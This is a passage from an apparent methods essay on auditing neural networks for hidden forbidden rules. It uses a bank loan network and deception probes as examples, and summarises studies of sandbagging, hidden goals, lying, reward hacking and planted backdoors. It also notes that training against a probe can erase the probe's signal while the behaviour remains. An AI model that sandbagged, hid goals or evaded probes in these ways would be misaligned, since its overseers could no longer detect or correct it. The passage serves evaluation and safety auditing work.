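An auditor who measures an AUC of 0.52 on 4,000 applications can conclude that there is a signal and that it is below the agreed limit, but 400 applications are too few to establish either. If the network had no information about sex, an auditor using 400 applications would be able to show that the AUC was below 0.55 only about half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 820 applications.

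A network that identified sex perfectly in 5% of applications and not at all in the rest would still be within the agreed limit, because its AUC would be only 0.549. An auditor who would object to that needs a stricter limit, or a test that doesn't average over all the applications.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) shows how tight a bound can be with enough data. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. In 11,216 paired trials on two of the models, the answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.5007, and an equivalence test showed that the advantage over chance was below 0.0015. This bound applies only to the models' answers. A linear probe on the same two models' activations detected the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy.

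Ferrara reported the tightest bound the data supported instead of choosing a margin beforehand. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such results exclusion bounds rather than strict declarations of equivalence. They are still informative, but a researcher who may choose the margin afterwards can call almost any result "equivalent to zero".

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a benchmark for models' tendency to agree with users, distinguishes confirmed nulls from unresolved results. In one test of a possible position effect, 196 items were enough to show that any effect was smaller than 4.5 percentage points, which the paper calls a confirmed null. Another test had fewer items and could only rule out effects larger than 15.2 points, so the paper calls its result unresolved.

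If the bank wants to claim that its training method produces networks that ignore sex, it has to train and test several networks, because each network counts as a single observation no matter how many applications it is tested on. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two training methods whose average AUCs were within 0.006 of each other. With two networks per method, there was only about a 3% chance of showing that the methods were equivalent to within 0.01. An 80% chance would have required about twelve networks per method, even if the methods were truly identical.

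### Rules that act only on rare inputs

For rarer signals, the AUC is almost useless. If the network computed an applicant's sex perfectly but for only one application in 10,000, perhaps for large business loans in one region, the AUC would be 0.5001. The auditor would need about 200 million test applications to distinguish that from chance with 80% power.

A better method is to set the probe's cutoff so high that an application without the feature almost never exceeds it, then count the applications that do. If the feature occurs in a fraction p of applications, the probability that n random applications all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. So if none of 3,000 random applications shows the feature, its frequency is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the same calculation for drug trials in which no patient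 suffers a particular harm, using 3/n as a shortcut for the upper limit.

If a rule is active on one input in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 inputs has a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that reducing this to 5% would take almost 30,000 inputs. The rule would still matter to a bank that receives 500,000 applications a year, because it would affect about 50 people.

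Clean samples can still be useful evidence, depending on which harm rates are being compared. Kaur considers a test in which none of 520 prompts produces a harmful output. This result multiplies the odds that the model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 0.77.

The 0.1% bound also requires the probe to recognise the feature whenever it occurs. If the probe recognises only half the cases, the bound doubles to 0.2%. A probe that wrongly flags 1% of applications will produce about 30 false alarms in 3,000, so the auditor will rarely see zero flags and will need another way to check the flagged cases.

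The inputs should also be independent. Applications from the same employer may contain nearly identical letters, and ten such letters provide little more information than one. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of inputs in a group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 applications provide as much information as about 1,580 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.19%.

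Even a large independent sample covers only the population it came from. An auditor who gets a clean result on last year's personal loans cannot assume the network handles business loans the same way without some reason to expect the two to be alike.

### What targeted inputs add and assume

If the auditor suspects that the rule applies to large business loans, they can test 300 of those applications. If none shows the feature, the auditor can estimate that its frequency within that group is at most about 1%. If the group made up one in 10,000 applications, a random sample of 3,000 would usually contain none of them.

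In a made-up example from Kaur, a search would find the behaviour in 90% of models with elevated risk and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed search divides the odds of elevated risk by nine. Random testing would need about 4,400 prompts, none of them producing harm, to have the same effect if the harm rates were 0.1% for elevated-risk models and 0.05% for acceptable ones. But the auditor has to learn the 90% figure by trying the search on a model known to have the behaviour. A search in which each prompt depends on the previous replies counts as only one trial, even if it uses a hundred prompts.

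Testing with targeted applications depends mainly on the auditor having guessed the right condition. Someone who tests large business loans will learn nothing about a rule that applies only to women returning from a career break. Targeted applications can also be unrealistic, and the network may then treat them differently from genuine ones. Even if the auditor finds the feature, they can't work out how often it occurs in practice without knowing how common such applications are.

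Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, encountered these problems with events that occur once in 100,000 to once in a billion inputs. Methods that search for inputs and then correct for how common those inputs are often found no triggering input for the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero. An auditor could mistake that failed search for evidence that no such input exists. Searching among possible activations instead reduced the number of zero estimates, but this method relies on an estimate of which activations are typical, and Parulekar and Liu tested it only on small models.

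Auditors can also extrapolate from the inputs they have tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each query was to produce a harmful response and studied how the highest of these probabilities grew as they tried more queries. The trend let them forecast behaviour at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This method should work best when some tested inputs come close to triggering the behaviour, and it might miss a rule that depends on one exact phrase.

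The auditor may not have to know the condition. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. The second model has no opportunity to learn the hidden behaviour, so the two models' activations differ sharply on prompts that trigger it. The method assumes that the harmless prompts contain no triggers, and the auditor may still have to run a prompt that triggers the behaviour, or one close to it, to see the difference.

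Some rules rarely apply but depend on a feature that the network often computes. A network might compute every applicant's sex but use it only for large business loans. A probe for sex would then succeed on an ordinary sample, but the auditor would need the targeted applications to find out when the network uses that feature.

### Behaviours that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls a network's training can plant behaviours that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the finished network. This worst case involves deliberate sabotage, and the proof does not show that ordinary training produces such behaviours.

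There is some reason to think learning from examples wouldn't produce rules with this kind of protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers hidden rules that enter training only through the labels of the examples, as a bias might enter through loan officers' past decisions. If training can teach a network such a rule, someone with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and reconstruct it. Kaneko tested this on four language models, using one secret rule that was easy to learn and one that was cryptographically hard. The attacker's success in planting the easy rule and the defender's success in reconstructing it rose together, while both stayed at chance for the hard rule.

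The result is of limited use to the bank's auditor. To repeat the training, the auditor would need a network about as capable as the original, and Kaneko considers a linear probe a poor substitute. The auditor would also need examples labelled by whether the hidden rule applies, and an auditor who has never seen the rule in action has none. Kaneko's proof covers only how to reconstruct a rule from such examples and does not address how an auditor would discover that the rule exists.

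## Testing the audit on networks known to have the rule

How much weight a negative result deserves depends on the audit's sensitivity, which the calculations so far have assumed. The auditor can estimate it with a positive control, by running the same audit on networks known to have the forbidden rule. Medical laboratories do something similar when they include a sample known to contain the virus in a batch of tests. If that sample tests negative, the laboratory can't trust the other negative results in the batch.

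### Planting the rule in copies of the network

Suppose a colleague of the auditor makes 20 copies of the bank's network and trains each one further on past applications. For ten copies, the colleague first lowers the women's target scores so that these copies learn the forbidden rule. The other ten train on the original scores. All 20 need the same amount of further training, because otherwise the audit might distinguish the two groups by how much training they had rather than by the rule.

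The colleague then swaps names and pronouns in some applications to check that the planted copies score women lower and the clean copies don't. If the clean copies also score women lower, the bank's network probably already had the rule, and the colleague needs to copy an earlier version.

Finally, the colleague gives the copies random code names and hands them to the auditor. The auditor trains a new probe on each copy, using the same labels, layers, token positions, number of applications and threshold as for the bank's network, and reports which copies have the rule. The share of planted copies reported as having the rule estimates the audit's sensitivity, and the share of clean copies reported as having it estimates the false-alarm rate. Both estimates make the audit look better than it is if the auditor adjusts the threshold after learning which copies are which.

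An audit that consists only of a probe for sex would quickly fail this test. It would probably flag all 20 copies because the applications include first names.

### How much ten planted copies can show

Suppose the audit finds the rule in nine of the ten planted copies. Its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 99.7%. If the true sensitivity were at the lower end, the audit would have only a 2.5% chance of finding nine or more of the ten, and at the upper end it would have the same chance of finding nine or fewer.

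With a prior of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability that a network has the rule after a negative result is 1.2% if the sensitivity is 0.9, but 4.9% if it is at the lower end of the interval. Testing more copies narrows this gap slowly, as the next table shows for audits that find 90% of the planted copies.

| Planted copies found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Probability of the rule after a negative, at the lower end |
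|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 56% to 99.7% | 4.9% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 98.8% | 3.6% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 96.7% | 2.5% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95.1% | 2.0% |

If the audit detects the rule in all ten planted copies, the confidence interval for its sensitivity still extends down to 69%. At that sensitivity, a negative result leaves a 3.5% chance that the network has the rule. If the stakes require a sensitivity of about 0.991, the auditor would need to test more than 300 planted copies without a miss.

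The lower end is a cautious figure rather than a best guess. An auditor who thought every sensitivity from 0 to 1 equally likely before the test should expect a sensitivity of 0.83 after finding nine of ten. A negative result then leaves a 1.9% chance that the network has the rule. It seems reasonable to act on the best guess when a mistake would do modest harm, and to give the bank both figures.

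The clean copies have the same problem. If the audit flags none of ten, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, and showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 clean copies with no false alarms. This uncertainty mostly affects positive results. If the false-alarm rate were 26% instead of 5%, a positive result from an audit with a sensitivity of 0.9 would raise the probability of the rule to 28% instead of 67%, while a negative result would lower it to 1.5% instead of 1.2%. An auditor who can make only a few copies and hopes to report that the rule is absent should therefore plant the rule in most of them.

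All these intervals assume that the bank's network, if it has the rule, resembles a random draw from the planted copies. Ten copies that learned the rule from the same altered scores may well store it the same way, in which case the audit will tend to detect the rule in all of them or in none.

### Blind tests of deception probes

Researchers have tested probes on language models trained or prompted to deceive, but rarely on enough models to estimate sensitivity. Many of these tests use a method published in 2025 by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes the training data as 306 pairs. Each pair presents the same true statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, after an instruction to speak as an honest person and after an instruction to speak as a dishonest one. A linear probe learns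 to distinguish the two versions. It then scores every token of a new response, and the average is the response's deception score.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included probes of this kind in a blind test. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team prepared five language models, of which three were benign and two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that those two models still had the hidden abilities. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

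The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three benign models, and the only model it considered safe to deploy, Cedar, was a sandbagger. Later, when it could also retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the game's scoring rules led the team to exaggerate its probabilities, but the team also did badly at ranking the models by how likely they were to be sandbagging.

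The probes did better than the team. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised on many tasks, and more consistently than any other model's. But the probes missed the second sandbagger, Oak, and some harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, set off false alarms. One benign model looked suspicious only because the team had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared with a larger and more varied set.

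The team largely ignored the probes because it couldn't tell whether they were detecting deception. But it did run a simple positive control, instructing each model to underperform and checking whether the deception score rose. The score didn't rise on Oak, so the team rightly disregarded the probe there. Without the control, a low score could easily have been mistaken for evidence that Oak was honest.

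Detecting one of two sandbagging models gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues say that the ten models in their trial and final games are too few to estimate detection rates.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an earlier game in 2025 that had a more encouraging result. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways its developers did not intend. But all four teams audited the same model, and they used several techniques, so the result is weak evidence of how often any one technique would find a different objective. The game also included no benign models, so it could not reveal false alarms.

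Larger tests show that probe performance can vary widely between models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations labelled by whether they contained a statement the model had reason to believe was false. They then tested the method on eight models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. The probe had to distinguish a model's false denials of its own goal from its honest denials of goals it didn't have. Its AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last.

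Seven of these models came from an earlier study, which had found probes ineffective in the same setting. That negative result was evidently due to the probes used, rather than the absence of a signal. However, a much simpler method did about as well as the elaborate probe. Comparing the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" when asked whether it had been truthful gave a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

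The probe's sensitivity transferred badly between types of user in the eighth model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves. The model steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. On enterprise conversations, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. On free-tier conversations, it flagged 2% of the same denials, no more than its false-alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, in a sense doesn't believe that it has the goal. An auditor who had measured a sensitivity of 94% on enterprise conversations and then audited only free-tier ones would almost certainly have missed the rule.

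A high AUC in a control can also mislead. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for falsification by AI agents and reported an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it detected only 18.9%. If an audit detected 18.9% of networks with the rule and wrongly flagged 1% of those without it, a negative result would lower a 10% prior that a network has the rule only to 8.3%, although a positive result would raise it to 68%. The auditor should therefore count hits at the threshold the audit will use.

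The planted behaviour also has to be the kind that the audit is meant to detect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-tested eight published linear probes on models playing characters who say false things, and found that a probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly in chat. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUC by 0.032, whereas choosing the best one for each kind improved it by 0.108. The second figure overstates the improvement because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results, but it suggests that a probe's success on one kind of deception is a poor guide to its success on another.

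### Success with one feature and failure with another

Some auditors skip the probe and look for features that already have a suitable label. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with a party game in which players secretly belong to opposing teams. Each language model received a transcript in which it was the secret leader of one team and the other players demanded to know its allegiance. All 38 models lied at least once.

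The researchers then examined a Gemma model with a sparse autoencoder whose features had automatically generated labels. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only one feature, labelled as secrecy in interactions, responded reliably. In a Llama model, turning more than 100 deception-related features up or down did not stop the lying.

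A likely reason is that automatic labels describe the kind of text on which a feature is active, and a feature that is active on stories about betrayal need not be active when the model itself is lying. If these features stay inactive in an unknown model, that is therefore almost no evidence that the model isn't lying. The result is a reason to distrust the labels, but not probes trained on examples of lying.

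DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the features active when it made the trade with those active when it refused. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. But the features that differed most included ones for trade-execution code and quantity fields in data, so the clusters may reflect whether the model traded rather than whether it was dishonest. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and some models played the game only twice.

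A probe can also succeed with several features and fail with a closely related one. In a 2026 experiment, a small language model processed about 4,000 simulated sessions with a login system. Three failed attempts locked the account, and logging out reset the count. At any point, a session was in one of six states, such as "logged in", "two failures" or "locked". The text never named the state, so the model could determine it only by tracking the events. A linear probe identified the state correctly 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that used only the text. In sessions where the order of events mattered, the probe was correct 80.8% of the time, while no method that ignored order could exceed 60.4%.

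But the probe could not distinguish "two failures" from "locked". When the list of events alone did not settle which was correct, the probe was correct 50.8% of the time, and no layer gave meaningfully better results. Stating the rules at the start of the session raised accuracy only to 56%. The experimenter concluded that the model does not store the count.

The probe's success with the other states makes this negative result somewhat more informative, because it shows that the labels and software worked and that the probe could read a state that depended on the order of events. But the model can recognise most of the other states from a single event, such as a successful login, whereas "two failures" requires counting. The model might store a count in a form that no weighted sum can detect, even if the probe reads "logged in" correctly. The macaque scans had the same weakness, since they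 revealed which way a face was turned but not whose it was.

The experimenter also trained two new probes on separate halves of the data. Where the original probe had been wrong about these states, the new probes agreed with each other only 34% of the time. If the activations held a clear but mistaken count that linear probes could detect, both probes should usually have predicted the same wrong state, so the low agreement is decent evidence against such a count. The activations could still hold a correct count in a form that linear probes miss.

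Results from right after a failed attempt suggest that some signal was readable. There, the probe correctly identified "two failures" 82% of the time and "locked" 59% of the time. A probe that could not distinguish the two would have labelled the same share of both groups "two failures", so the two figures would have added up to at most 100%, not 141%. The signal may have been something trivial, such as the length of the session or the total number of failed attempts, and it faded after a few uneventful turns. Still, the auditor should test those positions separately before reporting that the count is absent.

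A proper control would be a copy of the model trained until it could reliably predict whether the next login attempt was allowed, which requires keeping count. If the same probe separated the two states in that copy, its failure on the original would be strong evidence that the original kept no count in that form. If the probe also failed on the copy, its failure on the original would be very weak evidence.

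### Whether planted rules are easier to find

A rule that someone recently planted in a network may be much easier to detect than one the network learned over months of ordinary training. If so, positive controls overstate the audit's sensitivity.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found evidence of this in 33 language models trained on narrow topics. They compared each model's activations on the first few words of unrelated web text before and after that training. The average difference often revealed the topic. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good as agents that could only question the models at identifying the training's general purpose, and over 30 times better at identifying specific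 details.

The researchers suspect that the trace arises because all the training examples share a topic, so the model learns to represent that topic constantly. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace, but sometimes the model also learned the planted facts less well. A standard probe audit doesn't compare the network with an earlier version, so it may not benefit from this trace. But the trace shows that planting a rule can change a network broadly, including how it processes unrelated inputs.

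Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection more directly. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily their tools found the quirk were therefore unlikely to come from differences in its strength.

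The differences were large. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the correct quirk about 41% of the time on average, but only about 11% of the time when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's normal training data, the most realistic of the seven methods. The order of the training examples hardly mattered. Diluting the quirk with unrelated data did not reliably make the test harder. In eight comparisons, it substantially lowered this tool's success twice, raised it twice and made little difference in the other four. None of the tools was a linear probe, so the gap may differ in size for a probe audit.

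Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar spread in 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. Averaged over a range of tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, even though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Tools that read the models' internals raised the agent's success rate in the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9% but lowered it by 3.8 percentage points in the hardest. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model without any.

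If the loan audit finds 90% of planted rules but would find only half of naturally learned ones, the probability that a network has the rule after a negative result is 5.5%, not the 1.2% calculated from the planted rules. Testing more networks with rules planted in the same way would narrow the interval around the detection rate for planted rules, but it wouldn't measure the rate for learned ones.

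The auditor can reduce this problem by planting the rule in several ways and relying on the lowest sensitivity rather than the average. One way should imitate how the bank's network would have learned the rule. If it learned from loan officers' past decisions, the colleague can change some of the women's approvals to refusals and train a network from scratch on the altered records. This is practical for a small loan network but much less so for a large language model. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours planted earlier in training to be harder to find, so a control that adds the rule only at the end is probably too easy.

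It also helps to test probes on behaviour that nobody planted for the test. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked six language models developed in China about politically sensitive subjects, on which such models often repeat the Chinese government's position. On all but the smallest model, every type of probe they tried separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUC of at least 0.98. This is good evidence that probes can detect something a model learned in its developer's own training. But the researchers used only answers that another language model had labelled clearly false or clearly truthful, and borderline answers would presumably be harder to separate.

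Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) provides another natural test. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three sets of agent tasks. It derived a direction in the activations from simple, artificial code examples and found the same signal when models reward hacked in realistic tasks. It reports that its probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases missed by monitors that read the models' written reasoning. So a signal learned from artificial examples can carry over to natural ones, at least for a behaviour this common.

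Such a high rate makes a negative result inconclusive, though. If 96% of runs contain reward hacking, and a probe with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% finds nothing in a run, there is still a 72% probability that the model was reward hacking in that run. The high rate also leaves few clean runs on which to measure false alarms.

No positive control can show that the audit would work on a network its developer has trained against the probe, because such training can remove the signal the probe detects without removing the behaviour.

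### When the right answer is uncertain

A positive control works only if the colleague knows which copies have the rule. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that for strategic deception, nobody currently has enough examples with reliable labels. They define strategic deception as trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Whether a model is doing that depends on its beliefs and aims, which are hard to establish.

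A model that makes a false statement may not be lying. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it has probably just learned a response to the name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. The model may also be playing a part. In a popular test scenario, which Apollo's researchers also used, a model acts as a trading bot and may lie to its boss about insider information. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may regard the exchange as fiction. The prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

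These doubts remain even when researchers plant the behaviour, because they still have to find out whether training also gave the model the beliefs they intended. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that their models in the sandbagging game may have had no firm conception of themselves as underperforming. If Oak was acting on reflex, the probe may have been correct to detect no deception in it.

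One reply is to target something much easier to label. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on statements that contradict clear evidence earlier in the conversation, such as a model misreporting the result of a tool it has just used. They report that detecting falsehoods still catches many of the most conspicuous kinds of misbehaviour. Sabotage consists of actions rather than statements, so they had to add a question after each action, such as whether the model had done anything the user did not ask for, and use the probe to judge whether a denial would be false. Smith and colleagues had already considered targeting falsehoods instead of deception, and objected that a knowing falsehood also depends on belief, so role-play and changes of belief remain problems.

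The one hidden-goal model on which the probe's AUC was only 0.63 had learned to underperform in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal, and they report that the AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may be right, at least where the evidence isn't in the conversation. However, anyone who reclassifies a miss as a labelling error after seeing the probe's score will overestimate the probe's sensitivity. An auditor should decide beforehand what counts as having the rule and then count every miss.

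Another reply is that detectors trained on simple cases may generalise to serious ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this could happen, but nobody could confirm it without examples of the serious cases. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* similarly argues that researchers can build probes for deception without understanding the model, but need that understanding to check that the probes work.

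The loan audit largely avoids this difficulty because its forbidden rule is defined by the model's decisions. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The model was rewarded for favouring applicants of certain nationalities and learned to do so in a way that its monitor did not catch. They think it is unclear whether a deception detector should flag this model. An auditor can much more easily determine whether it discriminates, by changing the nationality in each application and comparing the decisions.

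Proxies bring some of the uncertainty back. Suppose the colleague trains a copy to penalise career breaks more heavily than credit risk justifies. The copy's scores don't change when the colleague swaps names and pronouns, yet it may still break the rule. The same report from the auditor counts as a hit or a false alarm depending on whether career breaks are on the agreed list of forbidden proxies.

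## Testing whether the network uses a feature the probe has found

A probe for sex will probably succeed on the bank's network whether or not the network has the forbidden rule, so the auditor also has to test whether the network uses what the probe found. These tests can wrongly indicate that the network uses a feature it ignores, or they can miss a feature it relies on.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses some requests. A probe may predict refusals from a layer's activations only because an earlier layer computes something that causes both the activations and the refusals. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more or less often, a researcher can conclude that the layer affects refusals, but only for the prompts tested and the kind of change made.

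### Features that untrained networks carry

A high probe score doesn't even show that the network learned the feature. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) compared trained networks with untrained ones, whose weights were still random. In a simulation, they made each input a scrambled version of two hidden numbers and fitted linear probes to recover the numbers from the activations. Once the untrained networks had about 100 activations, probes did as well on them as on the trained networks. Each activation in an untrained network is a different random function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth function.

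Training mattered more in a real image network, DINOv3. Probes on its 768 activations predicted the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes with an R² of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The same network design with random weights gave 0.33, or 0.66 when the researchers tuned the probe's penalty on large weights. An auditor who compared the trained network only with guessing the average would overestimate the effect of training.

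Kutluozen and colleagues suggest also predicting the activations from the feature, to measure how much of their variation it explains. In DINOv3, the positions explained 18% of the variation after training and 2% before. But a low figure is poor evidence that a network doesn't use a feature, since a feature that explains little of the variation can still strongly affect the output. In the simulation, two kinds of trained network output the hidden numbers equally well, although the numbers explained 99% of the variation in one kind and 78% in the other.

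Their other suggestion, testing a probe under changed conditions, seems more useful for the loan audit. When probes were trained on scenes in one drawing style and tested on another, their predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.65 for the trained network and 0.23 for the untrained one. The loan auditor could train a probe on applications that reveal sex only through the first name and test it on applications that reveal it only through a pronoun. An untrained network is unlikely to represent "Emily" and "she" alike, so accurate predictions would suggest that the audited network has learned a common feature for both.

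*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparisons with randomised networks should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

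For networks, they propose applying the same probe to B copies with randomised weights and calculating

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

If the network outscores all 20 randomised copies, p is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the usual 5% threshold. If one copy matches its score, p rises to 0.095.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model, with 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At every layer, a probe could tell positive sentences from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the randomised copies. Even random layers preserve a good deal of information about which words a sentence contains. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed the test.

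Comparing a probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on a randomised one helps guard against claiming that the network learned a feature when it didn't. But similar accuracy on both wouldn't be a good reason to clear the bank. A probe could read first names from the loan network before any training, and training could then teach the later layers to use them to penalise women. The probe might do no better on the trained network than on the randomised one, even though the trained network has the forbidden rule.

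### Race in chest X-rays

The best-known dispute over whether networks use a protected attribute concerns medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists widely assumed was almost impossible. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses with at most 0.61, so neither explains the result. Race was still partly predictable from images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels.

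Those networks learned race because the researchers trained them to. It is harder to tell whether a network trained to diagnose disease also relies on race. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained probes for race on the last layer before the output of several networks. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each racial group from the others in one of their two datasets.

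| Network behind the activations | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic, trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Diagnostic, trained only on White patients | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe predicted race as well from the activations of the network trained on photographs, which included no medical images, as from those of the diagnostic networks. Its success on the diagnostic networks is therefore not evidence that they learned to encode race from diagnostic training.

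It doesn't show that the diagnosis uses race either. Two tasks can use the same activations but combine them differently. In the loan network, let c be an applicant's creditworthiness and let s be 1 for women and −1 for men. Suppose one activation is c + s and another is c − s. Half their difference is s, so a linear probe can identify every woman. Half their sum is c, so a decision based on the sum doesn't depend on sex, even though both activations do.

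Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. The comparison is roughly right at the last layer. The diagnosis score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so if the score tends to be higher for one group, at least one linear probe can detect the group. The comparison can fail at earlier layers, as the two-bit example showed.

The researchers looked for patterns linking race to the diagnostic networks' outputs and found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but they warn that their method could miss weak links. In some statistical tests, being Black was linked to the network's score for fluid around the lungs, a condition the network was worse at detecting in Black patients in one dataset.

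Later work hasn't settled the question. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that networks for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images all carry information about age, race and sex, and argues that this leads to unequal performance. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) takes the similarity between diagnostic networks and networks trained on photographs as a sign that the diagnostic networks learned to use race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all.

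The largest recent comparison, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), measured errors instead, testing 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. No model's AUC for disease differed significantly between races. But when all patients shared one cutoff, false alarm rates differed significantly between races in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 healthy images, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6.

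This pattern would appear if some groups got higher scores overall. Using race could cause that, but so could differences in age, illness or the way hospitals take the images. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern when the part of the model that processes the image had random weights, so that part doesn't have to learn about race for the pattern to appear. The classifier trained on top of it could still be using traces of race. A hospital can adjust its cutoffs without knowing which explanation is right, but an auditor needs to know in order to say whether the model uses race.

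Nobody can take a patient's X-ray and change only the patient's race. The loan auditor can easily swap names and pronouns, but changing every subtler sign of sex in an application is much harder. When researchers can't change the feature in the input, they often try to remove it from the activations.

### Deleting the probe's direction

The simplest form of ablation deletes the one direction that a linear probe reads. The auditor trains a probe for sex at some layer and divides its weights by their overall length, so that their squares add up to 1. The result, w, is called a unit vector. While the network processes an application, the auditor replaces the activations h at that layer with

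h′ = h − (h·w)w

and lets the later layers continue from h′. The product h·w measures how far the activations extend in the probe's direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

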